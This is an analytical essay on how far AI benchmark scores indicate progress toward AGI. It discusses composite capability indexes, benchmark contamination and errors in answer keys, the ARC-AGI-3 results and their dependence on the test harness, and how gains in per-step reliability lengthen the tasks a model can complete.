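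Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same approach to newer data, and by mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks. The pace clearly changed after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that feature. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. If scores had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the best would have been about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was five or six months ahead of the trend. That is a small discontinuity at most, and Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point.

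On the joined scale, the index rose by about 8 points in the five months from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, and by about 10 points in the six months from there to GPT-6 Astra. The pace was practically the same in both periods, while progress on Tier 4 doubled. The speedup between March and September was therefore more particular to mathematics than to AI in general. This fits Lee's breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At its release, Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematical benchmarks, but it scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

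Ho and colleagues tested whether such a scale could give early notice of a real acceleration, using simulated data in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. On the real data up to late 2025, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of their criterion of a factor of two.

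### Why AGI has no place on the scale

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the gaps between capability and difficulty matter. Doubling all of them and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, whereas Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves", and the index has no maximum. A score of 174 is 24 points above GPT-5's, but it doesn't show what fraction of the distance to AGI has been covered.

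Marking AGI on the scale requires a definition from outside it. A very hard benchmark would be a poor marker, because the hardest benchmarks have the least certain positions on the scale. When nearly all models score close to zero, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, and the scores are as poor a guide to distance as scores near 100%. Ho and colleagues suspected in December 2025 that they were overestimating the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The hardest ones, including FrontierMath Tier 4, appeared at the time to be well beyond any existing model, but Tier 4 was saturated nine months later.

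We could also translate the index into a measure with a natural unit. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. That makes the numbers easier to picture, but it doesn't settle what length of task would count as AGI.

The most natural marker on the scale would be the performance of a representative group of adults on the same tests. Burnell and colleagues suggest something close to this, with response models and a human sample for each of their ten faculties. But people and AI systems can share a scale only if roughly the same questions are hard for both. Otherwise, a person and a model can have the same average score but very different abilities, and "human level" isn't a single point on the scale.

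Even the ranking of AI systems depends on which tests an index includes. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon slightly behind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a rival index on which another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60, Opus 5.5 scored 59, and Astra scored about 57. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on both indexes. Such differences are too small to matter much for most purposes, but they matter a good deal to anyone who wants to announce that a particular system has crossed a threshold.

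### What else can raise a score

The response model assumes that right answers come from ability, but an AI model may have seen the answers in training. Suppose 40% of a test's questions have leaked into the training data, and the model gets all of those right and half of the rest. It scores 70%, the same as a model 0.85 units more able would score without the leak. Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the best benchmarks are entirely public, and want testers to use questions that developers have never seen.

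FrontierMath itself had an early problem of this kind. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to the test data while working on o3, which solved more than a quarter of the problems, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. This access doesn't prove that the answers got into the training data, and leaks can't explain the wider progress in mathematics, since nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to leak. AI's mathematical ability may have improved even if this score is suspect.

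Training toward a test is harder to rule out, because it doesn't require seeing any of the questions. Training a model on thousands of similar problems improves it at that kind of problem, and perhaps at little else. Epoch AI lists this among the weaknesses of its own index and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more aggressively. Ho and colleagues found traces of specialisation by comparing each model's scores with those predicted from its overall capability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies were optimising for different things. Coding practice is useful in itself and isn't cheating, but a specialised model's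 best score may not reflect its other abilities.

The choice of tasks also biases the results of all models. Benchmarks are easier to run when a program can check the answers, and such tasks are also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Adding more mathematics and programming tests to a joined scale would not reduce this bias, because those tests share it.

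Another question is whether a test measures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that researchers regard as "representing" some task or ability, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a similar definition. Researchers need separate evidence that the dataset does represent the ability. According to the 2021 paper, researchers historically used benchmarks to judge how useful a method was in some application. Measuring general intelligence is a more demanding use. David Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Science News in early 2025 that company benchmark results were reasonable for comparing models but revealed little about ability in the real world.

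Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The 99 were not a random sample, since they excluded factual recall and anything with an image. If the same rate held for the whole exam, though, a model that was always right would score about 84%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% would be much closer to the ceiling than it looks. A score of 95% would then be a bad sign, because a model could reach it only by reproducing errors in the answer key. Such errors are not rare. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

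A suite of good tests can also leave out an ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a task by attempting it repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they struggled to do so. In most benchmarks, a model carries nothing over from one question to the next, so it could saturate dozens of them without any ability to learn from experience, an ability many people think current AI lacks.

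### An exam of easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people find easy, whereas most benchmark designers look for questions at the edge of what models can do. They took their categories from AI mistakes that had spread on social media, then wrote new questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five recent models got it wrong in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question that changed names, wording or layout but preserved the logic.

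Four people attempted each original question using only pen and paper. Kelly and colleagues dropped any question that fewer than three of the four solved, and removed many more for ambiguity or other faults. That left 544 questions in 136 families of four. The researchers keep about 80% of these private to guard against contamination.

They gave each question six times to 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, so by the usual measure the exam was almost saturated on the day it came out. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. On that, the same five models averaged 86%:

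| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, a 97.8% success rate would produce 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time. The model managed this much more often because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong on almost every try. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant and had little trouble with the other three. If the models lacked a general ability, they would probably have struggled with the whole family. These failures look more like blind spots, which may be easier to fix one at a time but are hard to find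 in advance.

Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, usually by misjudging a position or miscounting objects. More reasoning effort did little to reduce these errors. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic families but by only 3 on visual ones.

On the exam's candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on images, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A single difficulty for each question can't describe both groups, at least on questions like these, so "human level" has no fixed position on a joined scale built from AI scores. Model rankings on the composite indexes don't carry over to the exam either. Claude Fable 5.2 led both indexes but came ninth on the exam.

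The models are not necessarily worse than people at easy questions. Individual people got 90.8% of the final original questions right, and twelve of the models beat that figure on a single try. The comparison is rough on both sides because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that most of their human testers had solved and that at least one earlier model had failed. Nobody asked the human testers to answer each question 16 times. A person with a 90.8% chance of being right each time, making independent errors, would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. The exam is good evidence that single-try scores hide large differences between models, but not that people would do better on the strict measure.

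### Tests of real work

If a benchmark's tasks were the actual jobs people hope to give AI, there would be less room for a gap between the score and the target. Results on such tests are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI went further and tested models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that the verdict on whether AI could automate the organisation was "not yet". Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its own Capabilities Index. One small research group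 is a narrow sample of the world's employers, and a model can miss the employee standard while still doing most of a task well. The result is still striking because it comes from the organisation that publishes the index.

Even a realistic benchmark has to be judged against a definition of AGI. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) built a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate. They think rival tests are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because they expect the effects of AI to be concentrated in a few fields. Their approach is a sensible way to track where frontier models are most valuable, but a poor way to check whether a model meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work.

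### Three ways to read a saturated test

Some people take a saturated benchmark as a sign that the transition to AGI is near. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the benchmark was to saturate even if AGI were not near. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI, on some fixed definition, is less than two years away, and a 95% chance that a certain test would already be saturated if so. If the test had an 80% chance of being saturated even with AGI further off, seeing it saturated raises the forecast only from 20% to 23%. If that chance was 20%, the forecast rises to 54%.

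The first case is more realistic for a test with public questions and automatic marking that every large developer is working on. The second requires a test that is hard to pass without the capability that matters. For someone who expects fully automated AI research to trigger the transition, a private, varied set of AI research projects might qualify, provided that success on it carried over to real laboratories. Saturation also shows that AGI has arrived, by definition, when the test is what defines AGI, so a system that scored 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities would be AGI in their sense.

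By the same arithmetic, failure on a benchmark is more informative than success. If the test in the first case had not saturated, the forecast would have fallen from 20% to about 6%. Benchmarks are better evidence that AGI has not arrived than that it is about to. *Pathways to AGI* reaches a compatible conclusion, calling them probably necessary but insufficient evidence.

A second response, often given as soon as a benchmark is saturated, is that the test was narrow. A low score on a harder test doesn't by itself support that claim. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős. In the response model with equal slopes, the gap would mean only that the open problems are about seven units harder. A single mathematical ability that is still growing could produce both results.

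Showing that a benchmark is narrow takes a different pattern of results, in which a model that leads on it does worse than weaker models on another test. In OpenAI's own launch figures, the model that had just saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the lowest of the models compared, while Fable 5.1 scored 65%. The errors on Humanity's First Exam are clearer evidence, because they can't be explained by the questions being too advanced. So it is fair to call FrontierMath narrow as a measure of general intelligence, but not as a measure of mathematics, given what AI has since proved.

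The third reading, that a saturated benchmark implies nothing about the distance to AGI, is the right default when nobody has specified where the transition lies. It applies most strongly to people who expect a reorganisation, since there may be no particular score at which one happens. They can't treat the saturation of Tier 4 as a warning or the remaining errors on easy pictures as reassurance.

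Saturation can still be evidence against particular beliefs about the transition to AGI. Anyone who said that AI couldn't solve research-level problems until it acquired some missing capability now has to accept either that AI has acquired it or that the problems never required it. Saturation also shows how fast scores can rise. Tier 4 went from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, so a forecaster who defines AGI by some harder test of the same kind, on which models score 5% today, shouldn't assume that AGI is decades away.

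## What did the solving of ARC-AGI-3 show?

A direct test of general intelligence would spare forecasters much of this trouble. The AI researcher François Chollet has been trying to build one since 2019, and the third version of his test, ARC-AGI-3, is probably the closest thing to one. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% that September.

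Chollet objects to most benchmarks because they measure skill, which developers can raise by giving a system more practice. Suppose two systems both win 70% of their games at a new card game, one after 50 practice hands and the other after five million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this definition, AGI is a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

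The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says they are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The paper calls this gap a moving target by definition, so the foundation makes a new version of the tests whenever AI catches up.

### From puzzles to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help. The rules need only ideas that young children have, such as objects, shapes and counting. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

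Language models scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The versions of o3 that OpenAI later released scored under 3% on it. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

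Some of that progress came from practice. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours by the benchmark's number code, although nobody had given it the code. Chollet and colleagues infer that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. They also point out that reasoning models can do well on a private test if they have trained on enough similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results millions of times, until hardly any puzzle in that format is new to it.

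ARC-AGI-3 replaced the earlier puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click. The player is not told what the controls do or how to win. In the public game cd82, for example, the player has to copy a pattern by turning a container the right way round and dipping it in paint, and can discover this only by trying things. Later levels add new mechanics. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, to make practice less useful.

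### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 individual attempts (42%) succeeded.

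The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on how far it gets. For each level $l$, the human baseline $h_l$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If an AI completes it in $a_l$ actions, its level score, under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level it fails to complete scores zero. If the AI completes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, its score for the game is

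$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The final score is the average over all games. An AI that finishes every level in the baseline number of actions gets 100%, one that takes twice as many gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, completing only the first is worth at most 5%, and completing the first five is worth at most 71%.

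At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player. ARC Prize switched to the median player because one lucky run could set an unfair standard. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

### The scores

ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write for itself. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both figures for several of the newest models. These are the main results on private games:

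| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without labeling the harness, but a score so far above the model's standard result must come from the adapter. When Astra came out in early September, OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and put the difference in harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

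ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 results look like a threshold, but the cluster of scores near the maximum mostly disappears in the standard harness, where models have to rely on their own notes. Of the 19 models listed with a score between July and November 2026, ten scored about 10% or less, six scored more than 96%, and only three fell in between. Four of the top six appear in the table above, and their scores in the standard harness range from 49.8% to 81.2%.

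A model's ARC-AGI-2 score gave little indication of whether it could play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, but their listed scores on ARC-AGI-3 are 2.6% and 72.4%. Some of that gap could be due to the harness used to run each model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, whose harness is known, also scored high on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5%) and low on ARC-AGI-3 (7.8%).

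### How much of it was memory?

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's poor result to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of this record whenever the total exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about the last 40 screens of a game that might take hundreds of moves.

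OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other replaced the dropped text with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the human tests that the average person had scored 48% on the same games.

ARC Prize had good reason to want no harness at all on its official leaderboard. A team at Duke University had built one around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on a game called bp35. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such a score partly measures the intelligence of whoever designed the harness. After OpenAI's July result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet still ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark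 but accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided that testers reported them along with the cost.

For Astra, ARC Prize therefore ran both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
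|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it a great deal without it, presumably because the model then has to work out the game again on every move. Oddly, the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points in the bottom row, where effort is set to "none". If "none" means that the model does no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, so most of the gain must come from the way it keeps the conversation itself. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

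Better memory can't explain the whole rise, though. Astra scored 55 points more than Sol in the same standard harness. The gap was about as large with the memory settings on, when Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private games. A model had to be good at working out unfamiliar games and at remembering what it had worked out. Sol still failed most of the test with a good memory, and so did Astra at low effort with a poor one.

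The adapter let the AI remember its earlier thinking, as the human testers could, which made the comparison between them fairer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next, and Astra did this without any change to its weights. But the test ends with the game, so it can't show whether an AI would still be improving after a year in a job.

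### A step or a slope?

ARC Prize says Astra "represents a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". That is hard to dispute when Astra is compared with OpenAI's previous model, but progress across all companies' models looks more like a very steep slope. The record in the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% on 9 July, 30.2% on 24 July, 62.7% in early September and 81.2% in November. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's summer Fable models scored around 20%. Opus 5 beat the previous record by 22 points after two weeks, and Astra beat Opus 5 by 32 points after six. The July scores were therefore some warning of Astra's result.

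The rise in scores could, in principle, have been an artifact of the scoring rule. Because the rule squares efficiency, an AI that went from twice the human number of actions to the same number would double its efficiency but raise its score from 25% to 100%. ARC Prize's observations suggest that this isn't what happened. Before launch, the foundation had expected AI to finish games but waste far more moves than people. Instead it saw what it calls a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. Squaring makes little difference to the score of a model that either plays a level well or can't finish it.

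The extra weight on later levels matters more. On games of six levels, a model that completed one more level with each new version would score at most 5%, 14%, 29%, 48%, 71% and 100%, so early progress adds little to the score. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first of seven levels in one public game and scored 2% for it. The scores therefore understate what some of the models near zero can do, but the weighting alone can't produce a rise from 8% to 63%. The model must also be completing many more levels.

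The recordings of the games also show that Astra played differently from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by the latter two models and found that they noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never combined the two. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. Astra wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

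This is evidence that the newer models have a better way of handling unfamiliar games, and it fits a threshold within each game, where a player either grasps the mechanics or doesn't. It is weaker evidence that Astra introduced a new way of working, because Opus 5 was already translating games into algebraic notation in July, as The Decoder notes, and nobody has shown what changed inside either model. A sudden gain in general intelligence should also have raised scores on unrelated tests, but Epoch AI's combined index rose at nearly its usual pace between March and September. Chollet had also already used the phrase "step-function" for o3, which then failed almost completely on the next version of his test.

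### What the games leave out

The comparison with humans favors Astra in one respect, because only actions count and an AI can do any amount of computation between moves. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned a bonus for each one they solved, so they had a reason to hurry but not to save moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra learns more efficiently than people by the measure ARC Prize chose, but it costs about 27 times as much. That ratio will probably fall quickly.

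The games are also small, closed worlds. They wait for the player to move, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal. A player can get far in such a world without much intelligence. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing and only kept a map of every screen it had reached and every action it had tried there. In a preview of the benchmark, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time. It would do worse under the final scoring, which penalizes that kind of search. Nor could anyone map every possible state of a workplace or a laboratory.

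Modest systems have since done well under the final rules. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, took an openly available Chinese model, compressed it to fit on a single graphics card, and gave it a place to run code and keep files. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then records the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, without training on the test games. Frieder built it for this benchmark, so ARC Prize wouldn't count it as progress toward AGI. But the result counts against the view that the games required a fundamentally new kind of AI. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, and says no single component was decisive.

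Practice could also explain part of the leading models' success. The private games differ from the public ones, but a company could generate thousands of new games and train a model on them, as Chollet and colleagues suspect happened with the puzzles. Astra would then have learned a general skill at games of this kind, which is more than memorising answers but less than being able to acquire any skill.

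### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not AGI. Its reasons are that it had said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports.

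This does move the goal in one sense, but the foundation had announced in advance that it would. Chollet's criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". No single test can show that this has happened. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 was enough to show that AGI had not arrived, but a perfect score shows only that this set of tasks is no longer hard for AI.

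In 2026, ARC Prize changed the test in ways that mostly favoured AI models. It lowered the human baseline and began to report scores from the companies' own settings. But it still holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which no model has done.

The foundation's public statements were less careful while scores were low. When it released the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Readers could understandably have inferred that solving the benchmark would show that AGI had arrived.

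Chollet's criterion suggests that how long each new test lasts is a better indicator than any one score. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 15 months at most before a model passed 85%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months with the provider adapter. This is a series of only three tests, and companies now work much harder on these benchmarks than they did in 2019. But we would expect this pattern if the gap that Chollet describes is closing. Designers would find it harder and harder to make the next test, and there would be no particular day on which they failed.

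Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The series will still measure what Chollet set out to measure if untrained members of the public can do those tasks in 20 minutes. Otherwise, the test will hold AI to a standard that most people don't meet either, and a low score will no longer show that AI falls short of human-level general intelligence.

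## Can steady gains in reliability produce a sudden gain in ability?

If a job takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.99%, 90% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain jumps in exact-match test scores. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a useless system into a good one without any change in how it does each step.

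If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of steps that the system completes half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 69 steps at $p = 0.99$, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. When $p$ is close to 1, $H$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length of job the system can do.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress on short tasks can seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially. A model that scores 99% on a test of single steps has little room left to improve on that test, but eliminating nearly all of its remaining errors can extend the tasks it can finish from 69 steps to several thousand.

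### Experiments on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was getting fewer than half of its totals right. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

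The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made on turn 100. Very large models performed well with a long record if it was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. One likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

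Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps at once. Given the whole list of additions in a single request, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If their errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% accuracy per step. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would then produce an 18-fold difference in length.

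DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. That gain came from a change in method. Since a change in method and a small gain in reliability can both greatly increase the length of task a model can complete, a jump in that length is poor evidence of which one occurred.

The formula for $H$ assumes that the system never repairs a mistake. If it catches a share $c$ of its mistakes before they do harm, the length becomes roughly

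$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{(1-p)(1-c)}$$

An AI with 99% accuracy per step can do 69 steps, or about 690 if it catches nine in ten of its mistakes. Halving the share of mistakes that go unnoticed helps as much as halving the mistakes themselves, and doing both quadruples the number of steps the AI can do.

But a system may not notice its own mistakes. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra got a few questions wrong on almost every try, so rechecking its answers would probably not have helped much. Sinha and colleagues also found that telling models to verify their answers only partly stopped earlier errors from causing new ones. Even so, correcting mistakes seems to matter a great deal in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the testing organisation METR, attributes the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete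 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### How METR measures length

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps that a tester could count. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, therefore measured the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success $P$ on tasks of length $t$:

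$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the AI's ability and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

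From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks.

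If compounding errors were the whole explanation, a doubling every 3.6 months would require uncorrected errors to fall by about 18% a month, which is fast but steady improvement.

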